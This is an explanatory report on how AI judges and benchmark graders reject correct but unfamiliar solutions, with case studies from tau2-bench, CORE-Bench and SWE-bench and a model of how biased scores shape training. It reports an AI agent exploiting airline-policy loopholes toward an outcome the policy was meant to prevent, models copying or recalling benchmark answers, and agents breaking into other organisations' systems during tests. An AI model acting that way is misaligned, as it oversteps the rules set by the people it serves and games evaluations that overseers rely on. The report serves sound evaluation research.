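No column is best for every judge. The warning may make judges stricter, which would help those that are too generous and harm those that already reject too much. If so, some of these judges were turning down ideas that the conference's reviewers had unanimously thought original. The combined scores can't confirm this, because they don't separate wrong rejections from wrong acceptances.

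Lowering the judges' reasoning effort usually made no clear difference and reduced scores by at most 7 points. Giving them five abstracts of related papers improved only some judges' scores, by at most 16 points. Sternlicht and colleagues also built a judge on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches. It scored 78, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

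The researchers examined ten cases in which reading related papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge at first agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In the field studies of grants and journals, novelty means an unusual combination of existing pieces, so by that definition the judge penalized the idea for a trait that novel ideas usually have. In other cases, the judge called unoriginal ideas novel because the papers it read happened not to cover their parts. The researchers chose these cases because the verdicts had gone wrong, so they can't show how often related papers mislead the judge.

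Sternlicht and colleagues used a judge to compare ideas generated by stronger and weaker models from the same family. Changing the judge's instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 percentage points. When a paper uses a judge to compare two systems, a reported gain in novelty smaller than that may be an effect of the prompt.

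### Questions that judges liked and experts didn't

Sinhahajari and colleagues asked a model for research questions, which are simpler than full ideas. They worked out the questions behind each of 746 recent computer science papers. The model then received the earlier work that had inspired a paper and wrote five questions of its own. The judges scored the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

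When the judges scored each question separately, they often gave the model's best question and the paper's question the same mark. When they scored all six together, ties were rarer and the model's questions won more often. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's in 27% of cases when scoring separately and 49% when scoring together.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing where the questions came from. The table shows who they thought had the less obvious question.

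| Evaluator | GPT-5.5 | The paper | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' preference for AI questions is less impressive than it looks, because each comparison sets the best of five AI questions against one from the paper. If all six questions were equally good and the scores were random with no ties, each question would be equally likely to score highest, so the best of the five would win five times in six, or 83%. A judge with no preference for AI questions might therefore produce Gemini's 82%. This effect did not influence the experts' choices, because they saw only the paper's question and one already chosen as the best of five. They mostly still preferred the paper's.

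Evaluators who lean the same way will agree on some questions by chance. Two evaluators who each pick GPT-5.5 80% of the time, for example, will agree on 68% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise random. The next table therefore compares the evaluators' actual agreement with the agreement expected from each one's overall leaning alone.

| Pair of evaluators | Actual agreement | Expected from leanings alone |
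|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 49% |
| The two judges | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

The two experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict from their individual preferences. With 50 pairs, Expert 2's preference for the human questions (28 wins to 19) could also be luck. The clear result is that one expert strongly preferred the human questions and two model judges leaned the other way. It would help to have more than two experts.

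Gemini reconstructed the "human" questions from the finished papers, and people who checked 50 of them agreed that the papers addressed them. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't explain why Gemini marked these questions down as a judge, since the wording was its own. But the papers date from January 2025 to April 2026 and were among the most cited in their fields, so a model judge might have seen some of them in training. A question that someone has already answered can reasonably seem less original, while an expert who knew that it had led to useful work may have thought more highly of it.

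The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, framed as research gaps and too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini directly how closely each question was tied to its sources, it gave GPT-5.5's best questions 1.35 out of 3 and the papers' questions 0.47, where a high score means too closely tied. Gemini could detect the fault but had not counted it against the questions when judging their novelty.

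The AI questions were also more unusual by an automatic measure of text similarity, so using it would not have corrected the judges if they were wrong. They were less similar in wording and meaning to the background papers than the papers' questions were. With a single background paper, the average similarity was 0.59 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for the papers' questions.

### A correlation of 0.159

Lu and colleagues ran earlier tests with models released in 2024 and early 2025. One test used the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected conference papers, matched on reviewers' ratings of soundness and presentation so that they differed mainly in contribution. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the accepted papers 2.84 on average and the rejected ones 2.85. Its contribution scores correlated at 0.159 with the reviewers' scores, and the best judge they tried, GPT-4o, reached 0.234.

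A correlation of 0.159 means that the judge's scores account for about 2.5% of the variation in the reviewers' scores. Reviewers are inconsistent too, and noise in their scores lowers any correlation with them. But if half the variation in their scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.22.

The judge did better on the puzzles with everyday objects, giving unconventional solutions an average of 3.02 out of 5 and conventional ones 2.60. Some of this gap is expected, because one of the three scoring criteria was how unconventional the solution was.

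Lu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the judge tended overall to rate the solutions as conventional or unconventional. In the text, they write that it classified a disproportionate number as unconventional, but in the caption to the figure cited there, they write that models tend to rate the solutions as conventional. The average scores don't show which is right, because one is just above the middle of the scale and the other is below it. Until they correct the text or the caption, the finding can't be used as evidence of bias in either direction.

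The judge's preference might not be stable. When the researchers asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, the judge's overall preference changed, and it contradicted itself on about 20% of the solutions. They also asked it the same question three times about each of 20 puzzle solutions. It gave the same answer all three times for 40% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. More than half of those consistent answers were wrong.

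The judge leaned more clearly toward "unoriginal" on film plots. If a score of 4 out of 5 counts as original, it called most of the plots unoriginal. That might be correct for most film plots, but half of this set were human plots chosen as the creative examples.

### What judges see and what they value

A judge that rejects a novel answer may not have detected the novelty, or may have detected it and given it no weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a method in *JudgeProfile* to distinguish these cases. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked which answer was better. They then asked about 87 attributes one at a time, including which answer was more novel, more creative, more original or more detailed, and which had the correct final answer. Each judge answered every attribute question with the pair shown in both orders.

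They then worked out how much each attribute counted towards a judge's overall choice, with a formula like the one that Zhang and colleagues used for typicality in HelpSteer:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)).

Here d₁ is 1 if the judge consistently rated answer A higher on attribute 1, −1 if it consistently rated B higher, and 0 if it rated them equal or its rating changed with the order of the answers. The weight w₁ is how much that attribute matters, and b is a constant. A negative weight on novelty would mean that a judge tends to reject the answer it rates as more novel when it rates the two equal on correctness and every other listed attribute.

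The judges' weights differed by more than estimation error could explain for 85 of the 87 attributes, including creativity, novelty and originality. The exceptions were depth and friendliness. Because judges weight novelty differently, testing one judge for bias against unfamiliar solutions doesn't show whether another has it.

They disagree less about which answer is the more novel, but only when they have a view. The table gives averages over 19 of the judges. (The researchers left out two very small ones that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time.)

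| Attribute | Judge sees a difference | Same view when order is swapped | Both judges in a pair have a stable view | Agreement when both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 28.1% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 90.7% |
| Creativity | 39.8% | 78.5% | 23.6% | 93.5% |
| Originality | 48.8% | 68.2% | 29.3% | 85.4% |
| Detail | 70.4% | 79.9% | 56.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct final answer | 37.0% | 81.1% | 21.9% | 91.4% |

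Judges were least consistent on originality among the five attributes. They repeated their verdict 68% of the time after the order of the answers changed, compared with 50% for random picks. The high agreement in the last column covers only comparisons where each judge gave the same verdict in both orders. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading instead, judges agreed about attributes in general no more often than they agreed about which answer was better (76.5% against 76.7%).

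Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the experiment with research questions, both model judges leaned in the opposite direction from the experts.

### Looking new and being improbable

A judge could reward answers that look novel and still mark down improbable solutions, because claims of originality can be written in very predictable language. Language models are trained on a great many abstracts that identify a gap and then propose a novel framework to fill it, so a text that follows this pattern looks new but is probable to the model.

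Some of the evidence fits this. The experts in the study of research questions thought GPT-5.5 was imitating the form of a research gap. Sternlicht and colleagues found that removing the warning against trivial novelty made every judge worse at comparing pairs that included AI ideas, but made little difference for most pairs of human papers. They suggest that AI ideas tend more towards trivial novelty. It can mislead people too, since the expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones before anyone had tried them.

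But the evidence that judges favour probable text comes from summaries and chat answers, while the evidence that they favour text that looks novel comes from research ideas. To test whether one judge has both biases, an experiment would have to vary both how probable a solution is and whether it is presented as novel. It could start with the Fibonacci task from the first section. The textbook function and the repeated-squaring function are both correct, and each could be shown with either a plain comment or one that calls it a novel approach. If the judge rewards the look of novelty, the second comment should raise the score of either function. If the judge marks down improbable solutions, repeated squaring should score lower with either comment, at least when the judge is scoring correctness and the problem is small enough that speed doesn't matter.

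### Correct but uncommon solutions

The judges in the tests above mostly assess novelty, while an agent's evaluator usually checks whether a solution works. The most direct test of whether such evaluators are biased against unfamiliar solutions would be to give a judge correct proofs, programs or reasoning steps, some common and some uncommon, and count how many of each kind it wrongly rejects.

There seems to be very little evidence of this sort, and no good estimate of how often AI judges wrongly reject uncommon solutions. The closest evidence comes from the puzzles with everyday objects, which have both conventional and unconventional solutions. But Lu and colleagues had the judge rate difficulty, unconventionality and efficiency, not whether a solution would work. A judge could give a solution the top score for unconventionality and still mark it wrong if asked whether it works.

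Such a test is not hard to design. It needs a way to determine which solutions are correct without relying on a judge, such as a program that checks formal proofs line by line or a set of tests large enough to catch faulty code. It also needs both familiar and unfamiliar incorrect solutions, as the invented figures below show.

| Solutions | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
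| Common | 95% | 10% |
| Uncommon, judge A | 80% | 20% |
| Uncommon, judge B | 80% | 2% |

Judges A and B both wrongly reject 20% of the correct uncommon solutions and 5% of the correct common ones, but they have different faults. Judge A also accepts incorrect solutions more often when they are uncommon, so it is worse at telling right from wrong when the method is unfamiliar. Judge B accepts them less often, so it is harsher on uncommon solutions whether or not they are correct. A test that used only correct solutions would miss this difference.

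Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, puts a number on this. It takes each acceptance rate, finds the point on the normal bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, and subtracts:

discrimination = z(correct ones accepted) − z(incorrect ones accepted).

For common solutions this is 1.64 − (−1.28), or about 2.9. For uncommon solutions it is about 1.7 for judge A and 2.9 for judge B. Judge B can tell good solutions from bad ones equally well whether they are common or uncommon, but it applies a stricter standard to uncommon ones.

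The higher bar is justified if uncommon solutions are wrong often enough. These acceptance rates would minimize total mistakes if about 63% of the common solutions the judge sees are correct but only about 15% of the uncommon ones are. If uncommon solutions are correct half the time, judge B is biased. As in the first section, the scores alone can't separate prejudice from a well-founded expectation. The problem is easier to solve here because a proof checker can determine how many uncommon proofs are right, and nobody can do that for rejected grants.

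A judge can also reject good but uncommon work for a reason unrelated to the probability it assigns the text. Developers often give judges a reference solution. If the instructions don't make clear that other methods are acceptable, a judge may fail a correct proof because it doesn't resemble the reference. A fair test would have the judge grade each solution with and without the reference.

Small biases can also add up when a judge checks reasoning one step at a time and rejects the whole solution if it finds a bad step. Suppose it wrongly objects to 1% of correct common steps and 3% of correct uncommon ones, each independently. It would then reject 18% of correct solutions with twenty common steps (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18) and 46% of those with twenty uncommon steps. A study that measured only single steps would find a difference of two percentage points rather than 28.

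## Agents failed for solutions their graders did not foresee

A test program runs fixed checks on whatever an agent leaves behind. It doesn't follow the agent's reasoning, as a model judge might, so an unfamiliar method doesn't in itself count against the agent. But the program can still fail a correct solution if the people who wrote the checks had only one solution in mind. The clearest examples come from benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. Anthropic has written about one of these cases, which concerns an airline ticket, in three documents.

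### The basic economy ticket

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for customer service agents in which a second AI model plays the customer. The airline part has 50 tasks. The agent gets a written policy and a mock database of 2,000 reservations, with six tools for reading the database and six for changing it. Barres and colleagues write that designers of such tasks word the customer's instructions carefully to help ensure "a single, solvable path". According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline attempt passes if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know.

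Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a task in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, so the designers counted a refusal as the right answer.

Claude first noted that it couldn't change the flights directly. It then found a clause in the policy under which all reservations, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Since passengers in the other cabins may change their flights, Claude planned to upgrade the customer to economy or business class and then move the flights. It noted that this would cost the customer more, but reasoned that the policy permitted each step.

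The expected response was a refusal, which would have left the booking unchanged. Claude changed both the cabin and the dates, so the attempt failed. In the announcement, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it failed only because nobody had anticipated it. In its guide to evaluations, the company also describes a "loophole in the policy" that gave the user a better result.

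Anthropic is less flattering in the model's system card, the technical report on its abilities and safety, where it writes that Claude had found a path to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Claude also used the upgrade with other customers, sometimes with the option of moving them back down to a cheaper cabin once the flights had changed. It reasoned that cancelling the ticket and booking a new one wasn't a "modification", and used that loophole too. Claude seemed to act out of sympathy. When one simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, its reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

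Whether the failing mark was right depends on the rule's purpose. If the airline forbids changes so that people who want flexibility pay for it, a customer who upgrades and stays upgraded has paid, and the airline has little reason to object. If the customer then returns to basic economy and gets the difference refunded, they have had the flexibility for free and the rule has no effect. The airline might also want passengers whose plans it can count on, in which case even a paid upgrade defeats the purpose. The agent works for the airline as well as helping the customer, and a human employee who spotted this route would probably check with a supervisor before offering it.

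The upgrade can be read as legitimate ingenuity or as a forbidden solution, and the grader fails it either way. An agent that refused would pass, whether it never noticed the upgrade or noticed it and judged that the airline wouldn't want it. The common advice to grade results rather than steps wouldn't have helped, because this grader already graded the result.

When Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it prohibited every way of changing a flight, Claude stopped using the loopholes. The original failures therefore had more to do with the policy's wording than with Claude's ability to follow it. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

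### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench is a simpler case because no one disputes what the task permits. An agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after corrections.

Corrections to the grading account for 17 of the 53 points in the jump, or about a third. The rest came from a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and lets it act as an agent. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), written on behalf of the team that runs the benchmark, reports the two changes separately. The team had been using its own scaffold for every model. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in the company's Claude Code instead, the score rose from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the grading then raised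 it to 95%.

Kapoor isn't sure why the scaffold mattered so much. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have hindered a stronger one. The second explanation resembles bias against unfamiliar solutions, because the agent would have been held back by someone else's idea of the right procedure. But the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse in Claude Code than in the original scaffold, so a freer set-up doesn't always help.

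The grading errors are easier to explain. Results can vary a little each time a program runs, so the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula is

average ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs give 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, then s is 0.02 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.72 to 0.92. If the code gives exactly 96.124991 every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. This is how the grader could reject 96.12, the rounded answer mentioned in the first section. A rule meant to be tolerant became strictest for the results that were easiest to reproduce.

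Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and the grader rejected a reasonable interpretation. In others, Opus 4.5 used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the team expected. Only these last cases involve unfamiliar solutions. The team re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online. Kapoor does not say how many of the eight had each cause, so at most eight involved an unexpected technique. He describes these techniques as "slightly distinct", which is far from radical.

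The re-marking also started from failed attempts. An auditor who reads only those can find correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, so the corrections can only raise the score. The benchmark's own team checked the changes, which gives some protection against a developer's interest in a higher score.

### Rigid tests and other faults in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix has to pass all of the problem's tests, which the agent never sees. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

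The tests usually came from the same pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) as the human programmer's fix. They were meant to check only that fix, but the benchmark also uses them to grade every other solution.

OpenAI knew about this danger when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that many faults survived. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

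| Fault | Share of the 138 | Does it penalise unfamiliar solutions in particular? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | Probably |
| Tests check things the description never asked for | 18.8% | No, ordinary solutions fail too |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Unclear |

A problem from the pylint project shows the first fault. One of pylint's tools ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that say what type of data a function takes. The human fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the problem description never mentions. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the test file stops with an error before checking anything.

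The second fault is that some tests check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. One human pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. An agent that does only what the description asks will fail, even if its code is conventional.

So at most 35.5% of the audited problems, not 59.4%, bear on unfamiliar solutions. That is at most 49 problems, or about 10% of the full set. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 didn't solve reliably, so the share of the full set could be higher. A rigid test can go unnoticed if the agent happens to write the solution it requires.

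OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249.

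This estimate also combines different kinds of faults, including overly strict tests and misleading task descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a description that asked for one space where the hidden test required two, so the test penalised agents for following instructions. According to Anthropic, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, made a similar mistake in some of its own tasks. These tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions failed and models that ignored the stated goal did better.

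A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This figure again includes both tasks with ambiguous descriptions and tasks with overly narrow tests, some of which required the exact class names used in the original code.

### The same scores without the prejudice

The pylint test would reject an ordinary solution if its function had the wrong name, and accept a bizarre one if the name was right. In that sense it penalises differences from the original fix, whether or not the solution is novel. The state of mind of the students in Mueller's experiments could change the marks they gave, but a rigid test applies the same check every time.

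Even so, unusual solutions are likely to suffer more, because they have less chance of matching the original by accident. Suppose 100 agents fix the pylint problem correctly the way the project's programmers usually would, by adding a helper function, and 40 of them name it get_annotation. Another 100 restructure the code so that it doesn't need that function, and 5 of them include one with that name anyway. The pass rates are 40% and 5%, though every fix works. A reviewer who disliked restructured code could produce the same scores, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the cause was the reviewer's dislike or the required function name.

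Faults in human reviewers and in rigid tests call for different remedies. Human reviewers may disagree with each other, and that noise averages out over many reviews, but a rigid test gives the same verdict every time it is run. Once someone finds the fault in a test, though, they can fix it for every future agent by changing a line, which isn't possible with a person's taste.

Rigid tests also favor agents that can reproduce the original fix from memory. Much of the code in SWE-bench is public and has ended up in training data, and OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the name from the release notes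 of a later version of the software. An agent that had never seen the original fix would have had to guess the name.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

People find these faults by reading transcripts, mostly of failures. The developers who read them have a reason to look for errors that lowered their own model's score, and they announce the most striking cases. The collected cases show that graders sometimes reject correct solutions they did not expect, but they can't show how often.

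The rate also depends heavily on the agent. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, and f the share of tasks whose graders reject correct solutions. Assume that faulty graders are no more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. Then the share of the agent's failures that are false rejections is

s × f / (1 − s + s × f).

If f is 10%, grading errors account for about 2% of the failures recorded for an agent that actually solves 20% of the tasks, and 66% for an agent that solves 95%. Kapoor notes that the best agents scored around 20% when his team built CORE-Bench, and that many of the grading errors appeared only once agents were much stronger. This follows from the formula, since weak agents seldom produce correct solutions for a faulty grader to reject.

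It may also explain why two audits of SWE-bench Verified reached such different results. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) includes a check in which maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 fixes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%, but even 19% is well below OpenAI's 35.5%.

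However, OpenAI's audit checked whether tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's checked whether they had done so. Several of the agents in METR's study were also older and weaker than the models OpenAI was worried about, and many of their failures were probably real. METR's maintainers required more than working code, so an untidy fix that solved the problem could fail both the tests and the review.

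Neither audit measures how unfamiliar solutions fare compared with familiar ones. That would require a random sample of attempts, including passes. Without knowing the grades, experts would judge whether each solution was correct and permitted, and would separately note how far its method was from the usual one. Researchers could then compare the false rejection rates for usual and unusual methods. Reading only the failures is not enough for this comparison because it leaves out the unusual solutions that passed unnoticed.

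### Tests that pass bad work

Graders also make the opposite mistake and pass agents that should fail. Kapoor mentions that TauBench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. This could happen when the right answer is a refusal, because an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that refuses.

Some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks called broken were too easy to pass, because weak tests let incomplete fixes through. In 9.4% of all tasks, this was the main fault OpenAI's engineers named most often. Those tasks made up more than a quarter of the ones the engineers called broken. The investigating agents put the figure at 4.1% of all tasks.

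If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10 points of the best model's 80.3% score must have come from them. Some of these tasks presumably had weak tests. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied the answer from the project's history of changes. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that researchers should keep studying a benchmark after agents reach high scores on it, partly to find such shortcuts.

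METR's study gives the best measure of what tests miss. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed fixes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each fix or requested changes as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests and didn't have their usual automatic checks.

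The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. This is a reason to be cautious about using human review as a standard. Because of this result, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. They gave three main reasons: the fix didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, which included ignoring the project's standards. The first two are plain errors that the tests missed.

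METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents got one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

The study shows that the average passing solution gets more credit than it deserves, which is a reason not to relax tests wholesale. But it leaves the decision to human reviewers, who might have their own biases against unfamiliar solutions. METR recorded why maintainers rejected fixes but not how unusual the fixes were, so its data can't show whether maintainers rejected any good code because it looked strange.

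### When convention is part of quality

A maintainer who rejects working code for ignoring the project's standards is penalizing unfamiliar code, and is often right to, because other people will have to read, correct and build on it for years. If a project only ever needs the first twenty Fibonacci numbers, the textbook version is better than the repeated-squaring function from the first section. Nobody would notice the extra speed, and every later reader would have to work out why a table of numbers is being multiplied by itself. The faster method is worth using in a program that needs the millionth number, and a comment explaining it takes little effort to write.

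Unusual code is also harder to review. Reviewers know where mistakes usually occur in a familiar method, but have to check everything in an unfamiliar one. This takes longer, and some errors will still get through. These are practical reasons for the justified discount described in the first section. They matter less when something else can verify the answer, such as a program that checks a formal proof, or when the code will run only once.

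Companies have started to put these standards into benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than twenty open-source maintainers define what they would accept in their own projects, and graders apply those criteria along with ordinary tests. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says even the most capable models struggle with it. A benchmark like this measures what matters to the people who maintain the code, but an agent with a sound but unusual design may do worse on it than on SWE-bench. No one can tell from a low score whether the design or the maintainer's habits were at fault.

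It is fair to grade an agent on a convention only if the agent could have discovered it. The investigating agents in OpenAI's second audit therefore had access to each project's code, since nearby code often clarifies what a vague description leaves open. If every function in a file handles errors the same way, an agent can see and follow that convention. But an agent could not have found the name get_annotation by reading the code, because the name existed only in the human fix.

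Rules about what an agent may do are the strictest conventions, because a solution that breaks a real prohibition fails however well it works. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, which is a good reason to be careful about praising clever ways around a rule. When it is unclear what a rule covers, the most sensible response to the airline customer is to point out the upgrade and ask the airline whether it minds, but a grader that allows only success or refusal has no way to credit this. For real deployments, Anthropic advises businesses to write policies precisely enough to close such loopholes, particularly when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it.

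## How biased scores change what a trained model does

On the airline benchmark, an agent that chooses the upgrade loses one mark because the grader counts only a refusal as correct. If developers repeatedly trained an agent on the same task, each failing mark would make the upgrade a little less likely on the next attempt. Training could pass an evaluator's bias on to a model in this way. We can calculate how strong the effect would be in simple cases. The experiments are harder to interpret because most measure the variety of poems, survey answers or story names rather than the variety of solutions to a task.

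### A small preference raised to a power

Developers who train on preference data usually maximise the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution. A model that has learned as much as it can from the scores gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β).

A higher score multiplies an answer's starting probability by a larger factor, and a smaller β makes the factors more extreme.

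Zhang and colleagues took a base model as the starting point and inserted their equation for a biased rater's score, which is true quality plus α times the logarithm of the base probability. Raising e to the power α × ln(p) / β gives p^(α/β), so the two powers of the base probability combine:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If raters have no typicality bias, α is zero, the exponent is 1, and equally good answers keep the shares they had in the base model. Any bias lifts the exponent above 1 and widens the gap between common answers and rare ones.

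Suppose the base model solves a problem in one of two equally good ways, the common one 80% of the time and the rarer one 20% of the time. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the exponent is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.512 and 0.008, so the rarer solution's share falls to 0.008 / 0.520, or about 1.5%. The raters' bias is much milder, since they would still choose the rarer solution 30% of the time in a direct comparison.

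The rarer solution would have to be better by α × ln(80/20), or 0.83, to keep its 20% share. If it were that much better, unbiased raters would prefer it in about 70% of comparisons, and training on their scores would raise its share from 20% to 80%. Training on the biased raters' scores would leave its share at 20%.

The next table shows the rarer solution's share after training for three values of β. In the last two columns, the rarer solution is better than the common one by 0.4, so unbiased raters would prefer it 60% of the time.

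| β | Equally good, biased raters | Better by 0.4, unbiased raters | Better by 0.4, biased raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.9% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 49% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.006% | 93% | 0.3% |

A weaker penalty gives the scores more influence over the trained model. The model then produces the better solution more often if the scores are accurate, but almost never if the scores are biased against that solution by more than its real advantage.

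These numbers are only illustrative. The value of α is close to estimates from ratings of chat answers, but those estimates used the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to that average and not to the total, the exponent for a 200-token solution is only about 1.01, and the rarer solution's share falls from 20% to 19.8%. The same measurement could therefore mean that training nearly eliminates the rarer solution or that it barely changes its share, and telling which is right requires knowing how raters respond to longer texts. Real training also stops before it reaches the exact solution.

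The effect can build up if developers use the model from one round as the starting point for the next. If the raters' idea of typical text stays the same, the rarer solution in the example falls to about 0.1% after two rounds and 0.006% after three. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop, in which a model generates data, a verifier keeps the samples closest to its own reference examples, and the next model trains on those samples. Earlier work had shown that the variety of the data settles at a stable level if each model trains on all the data accumulated so far, including the original real data. The paper proves that selection by a verifier with a narrow reference removes this protection. In its mathematical model, which uses bell-curve data and a single preferred target, the variety shrinks towards zero. This can happen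 simply because the verifier's reference examples include too few rare cases.

### A good route that the grader often misses

Agents usually get a pass or a fail, so the typicality formula doesn't apply to them directly. The harm comes from false rejections. If an unusual route succeeds 90% of the time but the grader recognises only half of its successes, its average score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A conventional route that succeeds 60% of the time and gets credit for every success averages 0.60. Training therefore moves the agent towards the conventional route, even though it fails four times as often.

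The developers would see this as progress. If the agent started out using each route half the time, its measured pass rate was 52.5% and its true success rate was 75%. Once it uses only the conventional route, both are 60%, so the measured rate has risen by 7.5 points while the true rate has fallen by 15.

The unusual route scores higher on average only if the grader recognises more than two thirds (0.60 / 0.90) of its successes. The grader can therefore wrongly reject some of them without changing which route scores higher, and it can reject a larger share when the unusual route succeeds more often. If that route succeeded only 65% of the time, the grader would have to recognise at least 92% of its successes.

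The effect of rejecting unusual solutions half the time depends on whether the rejections are random or consistent for each task. A tired reviewer might reject a random half of them, and the agent could do nothing about that. A rigid test is consistent, so it might instead always accept the unusual route on half of the tasks and always reject it on the rest. An agent that learned to tell these tasks apart, perhaps because one project's tests are stricter than another's, would keep using the unusual route where it gets credit and switch to the less reliable conventional one only on tasks with faulty tests. Its true success rate would then be 75%, no worse than before training.

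### Collapse without biased raters

A model's answers can become too uniform even if the evaluators are fair. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reward models that represent human preferences exactly. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A model that only maximises the average score will always give answer A, because A scores slightly higher.

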